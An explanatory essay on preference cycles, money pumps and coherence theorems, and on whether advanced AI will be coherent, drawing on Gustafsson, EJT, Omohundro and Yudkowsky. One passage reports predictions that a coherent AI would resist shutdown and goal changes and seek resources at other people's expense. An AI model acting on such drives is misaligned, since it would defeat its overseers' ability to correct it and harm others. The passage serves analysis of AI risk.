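# Preference cycles and coherence arguments: can an agent that repairs its inconsistencies still be exploited, and will advanced AI be coherent?

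## What is a preference cycle, and how can it cost an agent something?

A preference cycle is a set of options in which an agent prefers each option to the next, and the last to the first. For example, someone might prefer onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. Decision theory, the study of choice in philosophy and economics, has mostly treated cycles as a fault, because an agent with a cycle may pay for a series of swaps that brings it back to where it began. Since 2007, several writers on artificial intelligence have used this and related results to predict that advanced AI systems will lose such faults and end up acting as if they maximised a single, consistent measure of value.

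### Preferences, gaps and expected utility

In most of this literature, an agent prefers A to B if it is disposed to choose A when both are on offer. The philosopher Adam Bales uses this definition in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), one of the more careful statements of the argument about AI. He wants to predict what AI systems will do, and the definition lets him leave aside whether they have minds.

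An agent that lacks a preference between two options may be indifferent between them or have a preferential gap. If it is indifferent, a small improvement to either option makes it prefer that option. Most people, for example, are indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills, but would prefer either pot if it held an extra dollar. A preferential gap is a lack of preference that survives a small improvement to one option. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none when a dollar comes with the egg. Both examples come from *There are no coherence theorems* by EJT (the forum name of the philosopher Elliott Thornley). Someone forced to choose between the egg and the album will take one, but EJT points out that this does not show indifference, since the choice may be arbitrary and the gap may remain.

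Completeness rules out such gaps. It requires that, given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A diner who can rank every dish on a menu, ties allowed, has complete preferences over that menu.

Height is transitive, as Bales notes. A woman who is taller than her brother is also taller than anyone shorter than he is. Transitive preferences work the same way, so someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa also prefers tea to cocoa. Someone who instead prefers cocoa to tea has a preference cycle, which violates transitivity. With three options and no ties, there are eight possible sets of pairwise preferences. Six are rankings and two are cycles, one in each direction. No numerical scores can represent a cycle, because tea would have to score higher than coffee, coffee higher than cocoa, and cocoa higher than tea.

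Expected utility carries the idea of scores over to choices with uncertain results. Bales starts from money. A bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = £3. Money is not all that people care about, so the theory puts utilities in place of pounds: numbers for how desirable the agent finds each outcome. It also puts the agent's own degrees of belief in place of objective chances, which the agent seldom knows. The expected utility of an act *a* is then

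EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) × U(*s*, *a*)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*, Cr(*s*) is the agent's confidence that *s* is the actual state, and U(*s*, *a*) is the utility of doing *a* in that state. Suppose someone thinks rain 80% likely, and gives 10 to staying dry with both hands free, 7 to staying dry while carrying an umbrella, and 0 to getting wet. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2. Taking it yields 7 whatever the weather, so a person who maximises expected utility takes it.

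An agent is coherent if some assignment of utilities and probabilities fits all its preferences in this way, even if the agent never calculates them. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who has a fixed budget and cares only about how many lives he saves. Robert funds every measure that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and rejects every one that costs more than $600,000, and no measure falls in between. His choices fit any price per life between those two figures, though he may never have set one and may find the idea repellent.

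### Where cycles come from

Individually sensible preferences can form a cycle. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a coffee drinker with a sweet tooth who cannot taste a difference of one lump of sugar and who, when two cups taste alike, prefers the one with less sugar. This person prefers one lump to two, and two lumps to three. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and so prefers three lumps to one.

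An older example, from *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955), is a Mr. S. who can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate because the prestige outweighs the small difference in pay, and associate to assistant for the same reason. But he prefers assistant to full, because the $1,000 difference in pay outweighs the prestige. Like the coffee drinker, Mr. S. uses one consideration to decide the narrow comparisons and another to decide the wide one.

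A group can have cyclic preferences even when none of its members do. If one voter ranks A over B over C, another ranks B over C over A, and a third ranks C over A over B, then the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. Gustafsson traces this case to Condorcet in 1785, and adds that someone who believes in democracy and always sides with the majority would then have cyclic preferences too.

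### The three-option money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It holds A, has $10, and will pay $1 for any swap to an option it prefers.

| Swap | Gives up | Receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (holds A) | $10 |
| 1 | A and $1 | C | $9 |
| 2 | C and $1 | B | $8 |
| 3 | B and $1 | A | $7 |

After three swaps, the agent has A again but has lost $3. It preferred the result of each swap to what it had before. Yet it also prefers A with $10 to A with $7, and it could have kept A and the $10 by refusing every offer. Nothing in its preferences prevents it from making the same trades again. A series of trades like this, each acceptable to the agent but together leaving it worse off by its own preferences, is called a money pump.

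The agent can lose money without paying at every step. In Yudkowsky's version, a customer about to get a slice of mushroom pizza pays a penny to switch to pineapple, then makes two free switches, first to onion and then back to mushroom. The customer ends up with the mushroom slice and one penny less.

Accepting all those offers is a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. A shopper follows a dominated strategy by paying full price for a loaf when an identical one is half price on the same shelf. Yudkowsky gives an example with no stated cycle. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange, trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, trades one orange for 2 apples, and trades another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. If she likes apples, she would have done better not to trade, however many apples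 an orange is worth to her.

An agent is exploited when another party gains from its dominated strategy, but an agent can also lose without an exploiter. In a talk published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined someone who would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley. This person keeps driving round the bay, wasting time and fuel without benefiting anyone else.

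The three-swap example assumes that the agent treats each offer as the only one it will ever get, which Gustafsson calls myopic choice. An agent that foresaw all three offers could work out that they lead back to A at a cost of $3, and decline the first. The example also assumes that when the agent pays for A at the end, it doesn't remember that it just had A for free. Gustafsson finds the standard pump unconvincing as it stands, because an agent that loses to someone who knows more about the coming offers may lack only information. He builds other pumps against agents that use foresight.

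The agent also has to value the money it loses. Gustafsson says that a person who does not prefer having more money does nothing irrational by giving it away. This requirement is easy to meet in most cases, because the pump works with anything the agent wants more of and can hand over in small amounts. Yudkowsky suggests that anyone bothered by the penny should think of the time spent shuffling slices of pizza. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which uses an apple, a pear and a quince as its example, notes that if money buys fruit, then an agent that wants fruit and loses money has lost fruit.

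The argument makes two further assumptions. First, the agent's preferences must be strong enough to pay for. Someone who likes C only slightly more than A may keep the dollar, although Gustafsson argues that anyone with a genuine preference would pay some price, however small. Second, the preferences must stay the same between offers. If Mr. S. changes his mind about the jobs from one offer to the next, he may never have had a cycle. Davidson and colleagues treat a job that he values differently at two times as two different alternatives, and say they would reconsider their verdict on him if they learned that he had changed his mind in this way.

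### Ramsey, Dalkey and the dishonest department head

Davidson and colleagues gave the first money-pump example and credited Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation with the inspiration. Mr. S. prefers being an associate professor to being an assistant professor, and a full professor to an associate professor, but he also prefers being an assistant professor to being a full professor. A department head who knows this charges him $25 to move from assistant to associate professor, and another $25 to become a full professor. The department head then offers to make him an assistant professor again, which would put him back in his original job after he has paid $50.

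Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes held that a rational choice picks an option to which the chooser prefers no other, and a cycle leaves no such option. This was their main objection to Mr. S.'s preferences, and it applies whether or not he pays any bribes. Gustafsson doubts that they meant to show that Mr. S. pays for something he could have kept for free, though later authors took that lesson from the story. The term "money pump" appeared ten years later, in a work by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips.

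There is an older, parallel argument about beliefs. In an essay written in 1926 and published in 1931, Frank Ramsey argued that a person whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability can be led to accept a set of bets that loses whatever happens. Philosophers now call such a set a Dutch book. In Yudkowsky's example, someone gives a coin a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. They are then offered 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails, in exchange for one apple. They value this offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they hand over one apple and get 0.8 back however the coin lands. An expected utility maximiser needs coherent beliefs as well as coherent preferences, and the argument about AI draws on both Ramsey's argument about beliefs and the money pump argument about preferences.

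### The argument about advanced AI

Omohundro brought these ideas to AI. The founders of expected utility theory, he observed in his 2007 talk, had begun from axioms, that is, from conditions that a rational agent ought to accept. He saw little reason to assume that an AI system with a complicated history would accept anybody's axioms. It seemed stronger to him to show that breaking them has a cost, and he recast the theory in terms of "vulnerabilities", which use up an agent's resources and give it nothing that it values in return. The accompanying paper, Omohundro (2007), *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that self-improvement makes systems converge on the design of a rational economic agent, and Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, repeats the claim. Yudkowsky later developed the argument and gave it much of its present vocabulary. In outline it runs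 as follows:

1. Incoherent agents are liable to dominated strategies.
2. Advanced AI will avoid dominated strategies.
3. So advanced AI will be coherent.

The opening premise covers every way of failing to maximise expected utility, not just cycles, and EJT denies that any theorem establishes it. Omohundro, Bales and Yudkowsky give different grounds for the claim that advanced AI will avoid dominated strategies. Omohundro expects a self-improving system to find and remove its own weaknesses. Bales, who sets out the argument in order to criticise it, rests the claim on developers, who will probably work hard to make their systems competent. A system that others can drain of what it values is to that extent incompetent. Yudkowsky makes the more modest claim that if humans cannot see a machine running in circles, it will look at least approximately coherent to them.

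An agent with cyclic preferences over three pizzas loses nothing until it is offered the right trades. An AI system that never received those offers could keep its cycle and its money, so being liable to lose money does not guarantee that a system will avoid cycles. Omohundro tried to answer this problem by contrasting evolution with self-improvement. He described a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. Natural selection had not removed this weakness because the bird's ancestors had not lived among shiny bumpers. He argued that a system that can examine and rewrite itself would consider possible losses as well as actual ones. His argument therefore applies to systems that can find and change their own preferences, and it gives much less reason to expect coherence from systems that cannot.

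Authors who accept the conclusion expect a coherent agent to pursue its goals persistently and to resist being shut down or having its goals changed. They also expect it to seek resources, since these help with almost any goal. Omohundro warned that, without special precautions, even a robot built only to play chess would try to acquire resources at other people's expense.

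## Do any theorems show that an agent must maximise expected utility or lose?

The argument about AI starts from the claim that incoherent agents are liable to pursue dominated strategies. Its proponents often support this claim with what they call coherence theorems. Participants in the debate all accept the proofs, but they disagree about whether any of the theorems links a failure to maximise expected utility to a loss.

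### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what an agent's preferences must be like for expected utility to describe them. Their theorem is about lotteries. A lottery gives each of several outcomes some probability, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with one prize. An agent's preferences fit the maximising of expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

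- Completeness: the agent has no preferential gaps between lotteries.
- Transitivity, in a form that also covers indifference: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, then it prefers a chance *p* of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance *p* of Y, with Z otherwise. This holds for any Z and any *p* between 0 and 1.
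- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z.

Continuity rules out treating an outcome as so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking for a gain. Take someone who prefers £100 to £50, and £50 to death. By continuity, there is some risk of death small enough that this person would give up a certain £50 for a gamble that otherwise pays £100. People take small risks of death for smaller gains when they cross roads, even though refusing all such risks may sound sensible.

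Independence is more contentious. Gustafsson describes someone who prefers a certain $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, because they don't want to risk getting nothing. They also prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because they might get nothing either way and so go for the bigger prize. But the second pair of options is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing added to each, and by independence that addition should not change which one they prefer.

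No utilities fit both choices. If we set the utility of winning nothing to 0, preferring the certain million requires U($1m) > ½ U($3m). Preferring the long shot requires ⅓ U($3m) > ⅔ U($1m), which means U($1m) < ½ U($3m).

If an agent satisfies the axioms, we can work out its utilities from its preferences. We assign 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Continuity ensures that p exists. Independence lets us replace each prize in a complicated lottery with its equivalent gamble, so every lottery reduces to a single chance of getting the best outcome, and the agent prefers whichever lottery gives the higher chance.

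This theorem implies that no utility function describes the preferences of the person who switches between the millions, but it does not show that they lose anything by switching.

### The other theorems

EJT went through the results that writers on AI cite as coherence theorems. These are the main ones:

| Theorem | What it assumes | What it concludes | Does loss come into it? |
|---|---|---|---|
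| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences over lotteries with known probabilities, satisfying the four axioms | The agent acts as if it maximised expected utility | No |
| Savage | Preferences satisfying a similar set of axioms, with no probabilities given | The agent acts as if it had both probabilities and utilities, and maximised expected utility | No |
| Dutch book theorem and its converse | An agent that bets at prices matching its degrees of belief | Some set of bets guarantees a loss if and only if the prices break the laws of probability | Yes, through beliefs only |
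| Cox | Degrees of belief satisfying certain axioms | The degrees of belief have the structure of probabilities | No |
| Wald's complete class theorem | Complete and transitive preferences over the results of each policy in each state | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, none of them zero | Yes |

The statistician Leonard Savage wanted a theory for people who do not know the chances, so he derived an agent's probabilities from its preferences. A puzzle due to Daniel Ellsberg, which Gustafsson also discusses, shows that some common preferences don't allow this. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather win $100 on red than on black, which suggests that they think red more likely. The same people would rather win $100 on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Since yellow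 wins both bets, this suggests that they think black more likely than red. No probabilities fit both preferences, so Savage's theorem does not apply to these people, but it doesn't follow that they will lose money.

### Losing bets and bad harvests

The Dutch book theorem, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, does involve loss. Suppose an agent will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if some claim is true, at a price equal to its degree of belief in the claim. If it gives heads 60% and tails 70%, as in Yudkowsky's coin example, it would pay $1.30 for two tickets that together return $1, even though each price is fair by its own degrees of belief.

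A bookmaker can guarantee a loss for anyone whose betting prices break the laws of probability. In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss at prices that obey those laws.

But these theorems restrict only beliefs. An agent can have faultless probabilities and still prefer onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who developed the argument after Ramsey, called degrees of belief coherent if they were safe from a Dutch book. "Coherent" is also used more broadly for preferences that fit expected utility, and the shared word has probably made the two ideas easier to confuse.

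Even for beliefs, the loss is guaranteed only if the agent takes the bets. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the agent can refuse to bet, and if the bookmaker took the opposite side of every bet, the agent would be sure to gain. Some versions of the axioms also require every logical truth to have probability 1. A student who is 50% confident in a difficult theorem breaks those axioms, even if 50% is reasonable given what the student knows.

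A companion argument about learning is meant to show that an agent avoids a guaranteed loss only if it updates by conditionalization, which means adopting the probabilities it already held on the supposition that the new evidence was true. J. Dmitri Gallow notes in a 2019 abstract on PhilArchive that the theorems behind this argument need non-trivial assumptions about what evidence the agent might acquire.

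Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to what the argument about AI needs. Suppose a farmer has to choose a crop before she knows whether the summer will be wet or dry. Rice is worth 10 to her in a wet summer and 0 in a dry one, the reverse is true of millet, and barley is worth 4 either way. Tossing a coin between rice and millet is worth 5 on average either way, so barley is dominated. Barley also fails to maximise expected utility, however likely she thinks a wet summer is. If she thinks it at least 50% likely, rice has an expected utility of 5 or more, and otherwise millet does.

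The theorem extends this match between being dominated and failing to maximise to policies, which are rules for choosing an act based on what one observes. A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that gives every possible state a probability above zero.

However, the farmer's harvests had numerical values from the start. If she had a preferential gap between a good rice harvest and a good millet harvest, no single scale would measure both. EJT shows that the proof would then fail. The proof treats each policy as a point, with one coordinate for its value in each state. It then finds a plane that separates the available policies from those that would dominate the chosen one, and derives the agent's probabilities from that plane. Without complete preferences, the policies have no coordinates, so the proof cannot construct the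 plane or derive the probabilities. Wald's theorem therefore cannot show that an agent needs complete preferences to avoid loss.

### EJT's objection

In 2023, EJT concluded that there are no coherence theorems, meaning that no theorem states or implies that every agent whose preferences do not fit expected utility will pursue a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. He also thinks that claim is false. An agent with preferential gaps does not maximise expected utility, but he argues that it can avoid dominated strategies by taking account of options it has already turned down.

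EJT traces the mistake to Omohundro's 2007 paper, which claims to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from the avoidance of vulnerabilities. According to EJT, Omohundro left out completeness, and so assumed that an agent without preference cycles has transitive preferences and that transitive preferences rank every pair of options. Neither follows. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C, but is indifferent between A and C, has no cycle but violates transitivity. Preferences can also be transitive when someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album but isn't indifferent between them either.

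EJT also complains that Omohundro left out continuity. Omohundro described his argument for choices with known probabilities as a simpler variant of one by Green (1987). But Green had assumed continuity and every other von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom except independence, and claimed to give independence "only a qualified bolstering".

A reader of EJT's post showed that an agent with no preference cycle can still be exploited if its preferences aren't transitive. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, is indifferent between A and C, and starts with C. It pays $1 to move to B and another $1 to move to A. The exploiter then offers it $1 to go back to C. The agent accepts because it is indifferent between A and C, so it prefers C plus a dollar to A. It now has C again and is $1 poorer. EJT accepted the example but replied that it doesn't cover an agent with a preferential gap between A and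 C, because a dollar may not be enough to make that agent prefer C.

*Money pumping*, one of the forum posts he criticises, contains a sound proof of a different claim, that an agent that satisfies independence cannot be certain to lose by trading lotteries. Whenever such an agent swaps its lottery for one it prefers, at least one result of the draw leaves it better off than if it had kept the old lottery. So no series of swaps is certain to leave it back where it began but poorer. Like Lehman and Kemeny's result, this shows that agents that obey a rule are safe, but the argument about AI needs a proof that agents that break the rule are unsafe.

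### A dispute about words and a dispute about completeness

Many readers objected to EJT's title. One uses "coherence theorem" loosely, for any proof that an agent following certain principles must have a certain property, which makes the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem an obvious example. Another compared the post to claiming that there are no voting impossibility theorems because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem do not always hold.

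The term "coherence theorem" is still used loosely. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, an introduction for mathematicians, calls the von Neumann–Morgenstern result a "classical coherence theorem". But when he asks why anyone should expect agents to maximise expected utility, he adds that competition may select against agents that are open to money pumps, which isn't part of the theorem. He also considers the classical picture's assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback.

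EJT replied that people may use the term "coherence theorem" however they like, but no theorem proves that every agent that fails to maximise expected utility is liable to loss. He accepted that there are plenty of coherence theorems in a weaker sense, but said they do not support the conclusion about AI. He is right, and the dispute over the term does not affect what AI systems will do.

Other readers said he was attacking a position nobody held. They argued that a very powerful AI might satisfy all the axioms except in one trivial matter that never came up. No utility function would strictly describe it, but that would matter little to anyone worried about AI. One of the writers he quotes had even said that the situations in which an incoherent agent loses might never arise.

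EJT answered that he was already denying the weaker claim that an incoherent agent would lose in at least one possible situation. He argued that some incoherent agents would not lose in any situation, even against an opponent who could make any offers they liked. If he is right, an AI system could remain visibly incoherent without being exploitable.

Yudkowsky replied with an attempt at the missing theorem. An agent with cyclic preferences would pay him a penny for each trade around the cycle. If the agent had no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump, and he did not expect the agent to object. He thought that this established transitivity and completeness, and that Wald's theorem would complete the argument. EJT replied that the penny trades rule out only cycles, and that an agent with a preferential gap can decline a swap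 that would complete a pump.

Readers still disagreed about whether completeness is a reasonable assumption. One thought it was, and asked for a realistic example of a powerful and economically useful system without it. Another suggested a system for which forming preferences over every possible trade would take too many resources, one that learns human values including the gaps in them, and one that falls back on a default action in circumstances unlike its training. A third expected any advanced system to work out which of two important options it valued more. None of them had evidence from an actual system, and the theorems don't settle the question because they all either assume completeness or leave preferences out.

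### Gustafsson's strategy

Gustafsson's 2022 book is the most thorough attempt to show that violating the axioms of expected utility leads to loss. For each axiom, he looks for a situation in which someone who violates it, but is otherwise rational, would pay for something they could have kept for free. The person must know in advance every offer they will get, so that the loss cannot be due to ignorance. If such an argument works for every axiom, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implies that a rational agent maximises expected utility.

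He thinks he has compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only an argument that is "almost" a money pump for continuity.

EJT points out that these arguments are not theorems, because they depend on assumptions about choice that may be false. Gustafsson also uses them to show what rationality requires, while the argument about AI requires a prediction of what AI systems will do. A very capable system could still fail to meet a requirement of rationality.

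### A money pump for independence

Let A be a certain $1 million, B an even chance of $3 million or nothing, and C nothing. Suppose a person prefers A to B because A is certain. When they might get nothing either way, they choose the bigger prize, so they violate independence by preferring a coin flip between B and C to one between A and C.

The person holds the flip between A and C. A dealer offers to replace it, for $1, with the flip between B and C, and they accept. If the coin lands tails, they get nothing. If it lands heads, they hold B, and before the draw for the $3 million, the dealer offers them A in exchange for B and another $1. They accept again, because they prefer A to B.

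| Coin | Refuses both offers | Accepts both offers |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | A ($1,000,000) | A less $2 ($999,998) |
| Tails | C ($0) | C less $1 (−$1) |

Doing nothing would have been better however the coin landed.

But this only works on someone who ignores what they will do later. A more careful person would use backward induction, which means predicting their last choice and reasoning back from it. They would see that they will buy A if the coin lands heads, so the dealer's first offer amounts to a flip between A less $2 and C less $1. That is worse than the flip they already have, so they would turn the offer down.

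Gustafsson avoids this problem by starting the person with the flip between B and C. If they pay $1 now, the dealer will make no more offers. If they don't pay and the coin lands heads, the dealer will offer to swap their B for A at no charge. They know they would accept, so refusing to pay amounts to holding the flip between A and C. They prefer the flip between B and C, even at a cost of $1, so they pay. But they could have kept that flip for free by refusing to pay and then, on heads, refusing A. Whichever way the coin lands, they are $1 worse off than they needed to be.

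The argument depends on the person being unable to count on themselves to refuse A. Gustafsson assumes decision-tree separability, the principle that what it is rational to choose at any point depends only on the options still within reach. Once the coin lands heads, C is out of reach, so the person compares only A and B, and takes A. Someone who could decide beforehand to keep B, and then stick to that decision, would lose nothing. Gustafsson argues against this way out later in his book.

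To apply the argument to AI, we have to predict that advanced systems will follow this principle and ignore options that are no longer available. EJT doubts this prediction when he discusses the money pump for completeness, and his doubt also applies to the pump for independence. If a system would lose money by ignoring its earlier options, it has a reason to take them into account.

The independence pump assumes neither completeness nor transitivity, so it can work even against an agent with preferential gaps elsewhere. But it works only against an agent that prefers A to B and yet prefers the flip between B and C to the flip between A and C. Expected utility theory also rules out indifference between the flips, because it requires an agent that prefers A to B to prefer the flip between A and C.

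Gustafsson deals with indifference by making A slightly worse, though still better than B. The agent liked the original flip between A and C exactly as much as the flip between B and C, and it likes the flip between the worsened A and C less than the original. By transitivity, it prefers the flip between B and C to the flip between the worsened A and C. This strictly reverses its preference for the worsened A over B, so the pump works.

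This extension needs transitivity, and Gustafsson's argument for transitivity assumes completeness. He also needs completeness to rule out an agent with a preferential gap between the two flips. His whole case for expected utility therefore depends on his money pump for completeness, which again assumes separability.

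## Can an agent keep cyclic or incomplete preferences and avoid exploitation?

An agent that knows which offers are coming can escape the three-swap money pump while keeping its cyclic preferences. Gustafsson credits this point to the philosopher Frederic Schick, writing in 1986. Suppose a diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She has an onion slice and knows that a waiter will offer to swap it for mushroom, then the mushroom for pineapple, and then, for $1, the pineapple for onion.

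She can reason by backward induction, starting from the last offer. If she held pineapple, she would pay the dollar to get onion. So taking the pineapple would leave her with onion and a dollar less, and she likes mushroom better than that. She therefore swaps her onion for mushroom and refuses the pineapple. She has paid nothing, and she prefers her new slice to the one she started with.

### Pumps that work despite foresight

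The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz designed a pump that works on this diner. The waiter makes three offers in all, repeating any offer she refuses. She will accept the last offer, because every swap gives her something she prefers to what she has.

Suppose she has already swapped her onion slice for mushroom. If she now takes pineapple, she will end up with onion less $1 after the last offer. If she refuses, the waiter will repeat the offer and she will end up with pineapple. She prefers onion less $1, so she takes the pineapple. Suppose instead that she turned the mushroom down. When the waiter offers it again, she will take it, because that leads to pineapple, while refusing leads only to mushroom. So at the first offer, accepting the mushroom leads to onion less $1, and refusing it leads to pineapple. She accepts, and two swaps later she has onion again and a dollar less.

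A weak point in this reasoning is that it concerns what she would do after refusing the first mushroom offer, and refusing would be a mistake by her own standards. Gustafsson accepts that someone who has just chosen irrationally need not trust herself to choose rationally from then on. If she expects to blunder later, the calculation may give a different result.

In 2020, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz published a simpler pump that avoids this problem. The waiter first offers to leave in exchange for money. In the table, accepting any offer ends the trading, and the reasoning starts at the bottom row and works up.

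| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | What she does, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $1 to be left alone | Onion, less $1 | Goes to offer 2 | Accepts, because she prefers onion less $1 to the pineapple she would otherwise take |
| 2. Swap onion for pineapple | Pineapple | Goes to offer 3 | Accepts, because she prefers pineapple to the mushroom she would otherwise take |
| 3. Swap onion for mushroom | Mushroom | Keeps the onion | Accepts, because she prefers mushroom to onion |

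She pays the dollar, although she could have kept her onion for free by refusing every offer. This time the argument doesn't depend on what she would do after a mistake. Suppose she could reach the mushroom offer without making a mistake. She would then take the mushroom, which would make her earlier refusal of the pineapple a mistake. So she can't reach the mushroom offer without making a mistake. The same reasoning, applied one step earlier, shows that she can't reach the pineapple offer without a mistake either.

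The loss can be large. If her preferences stay the same when all three slices cost a penny more, Gustafsson can add earlier rounds to the tree, each costing a penny more, until she pays over $1 million at the start.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed defends a strategy for avoiding exploitation called self-regulation. A self-regulating agent avoids, where possible, any step that could lead to a result it would have rejected if offered all the options at once. The diner would never choose to have onion and be $1 poorer if she could have onion at no charge, so she refuses to pay.

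Gustafsson answers with a money pump that leaves the diner no acceptable step. She starts with a ticket that gives her an equal chance of each slice. The waiter offers to leave her alone with the ticket for $1. If she refuses, he will wait for the draw and then offer her, for $2, the slice she prefers to the one she has drawn. If the swap is worth at least $2 to her in every case, she will accept whichever slice she draws. Refusing therefore gives her an equal chance of each slice at a cost of $2, so she does better to pay $1 now. Self-regulation cannot help, because she would have rejected both results from the full menu.

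Ahmed also replied that, even if backward induction shows that self-regulating agents are irrational, they still keep their money. Gustafsson calls this irrelevant because he is asking whether cyclic preferences are rational. But it is highly relevant to predictions about AI, because the supposed reason an AI would drop a cycle is that the cycle loses money.

### Planning with a cycle

The forum writer nostalgebraist doubts that an agent able to plan has to follow its pairwise preferences. In *a confusion about preference orderings*, an agent with no preference cycle is in state A and wants to reach C, but it can get there only through B, which it likes less than A. If the agent only takes steps that improve its state, it will stay at A, but if it plans, it will go through B. So an agent that prefers A to B may still move from A to B. On nostalgebraist's view, the standard money pump works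 only because the agent cannot plan, and such an agent would do badly even if its preferences had no cycle.

One of Gustafsson's own cases supports this. An agent receives an endless series of offers, each adding to its money, but if it accepts them all, it must give everything back and pay a fee. An agent with ordinary preferences that accepts every improving offer ends up poorer.

But the diner who pays the waiter to go away does plan. Her problem is closer to one nostalgebraist concedes in a footnote, that planning may have no clear meaning for an agent with cyclic preferences, because it always prefers some other outcome to the one it aims for.

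Gustafsson considers a rule that would give the agent outcomes to aim for. It excludes an option if she prefers another option both to it and to everything it beats. This rules out onion less $1 but allows any of the three slices at no charge. In the three-swap pump, she may therefore plan to take mushroom, then pineapple, and stop. But once she holds the pineapple, free onion is no longer on offer and the rule permits her to pay $1 for onion, so the plan protects her only if she keeps to it.

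nostalgebraist also argues that going round a cycle does no harm if it brings the agent back to exactly the same state. Any harm comes from the money, and the money then has to be part of the state. A reply in the discussion of *a confusion about preference orderings* holds that preferences apply to whole histories of the world and not to momentary states. Someone who likes red shirts on weekdays and green ones at weekends may happily pay $1 to change twice a week, and nobody has exploited them. But suppose that, for next Monday, this person prefers red to green, green to yellow and yellow to red. They hold a ticket for a red shirt, trade it for yellow, trade that for green, and pay $1 to get red back. By their own preferences they would have done better not to trade.

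nostalgebraist answered that nobody has preferences about complete histories, so a theory of them would say little about real decisions. The other writer replied that we can group histories together and ignore the details the agent doesn't care about. This seems enough to rescue the money pump, provided that the agent doesn't also care about the trades themselves.

### Memory and resolve

The diner would be safe if she could decide at the start to refuse everything and then stick to that decision. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this idea as resolute choice. A resolute agent carries out the plan it adopted, even when it would have chosen differently without the plan.

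Backward induction rules this out because it relies on decision-tree separability and so ignores options that are no longer available. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that this amounts to assuming the agent has no memory. Gustafsson rejected a similar charge in a forum exchange with EJT, arguing that an agent may remember what it could have had, but that this gives it no reason to choose differently now.

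Gustafsson distinguishes several forms of resolute choice and rejects them all. In the simplest form, the diner refuses the mushroom even though she prefers it to her onion and no more offers will follow. Defenders say that this resolve benefits her, since without it she would have lost a dollar at the start. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason for making the plan, but once she is offered the mushroom, she would get what she wants by abandoning the plan.

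She might instead make herself unable to accept. Gustafsson objects that the original decision tree did not contain this option. If the waiter can make it expensive enough, she will not use it and can be exploited as before. Or she might change her preferences when she adopts the plan, but then she avoids exploitation by giving up her cyclic preferences.

A subtler defence is that the diner cares how she got her slice. Schick suggested that someone might prefer onion to pineapple, yet prefer pineapple to onion that they could have had for free. Gustafsson replies that the chance of free onion is a sunk cost by then, and that it is irrational to care about it for its own sake. He adds that if any such distinction were allowed, no series of choices could count as evidence of a cycle. Anyone who wants to keep the cycle also faces the problem that the diner's preferences may no longer form one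 once the slices are described in this finer way.

The philosopher Brian Hedden compares a person's earlier and later selves to two prisoners who each gain by informing on the other, but both end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. Nobody concludes that either prisoner has irrational preferences. Gustafsson points out that the prisoners want different things, whereas the diner wants the same things throughout and knows what she did earlier. He thinks she should therefore be able to cooperate with herself, and he blames her cyclic preferences for her failure to do so.

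These objections may be right about rationality, but a machine that refuses the mushroom still keeps its onion and its dollar. The web essay *On Money-Pump Arguments* argues, relatedly, that separability fails for updateless agents, which follow the policy that looked best at the outset instead of choosing afresh at each step.

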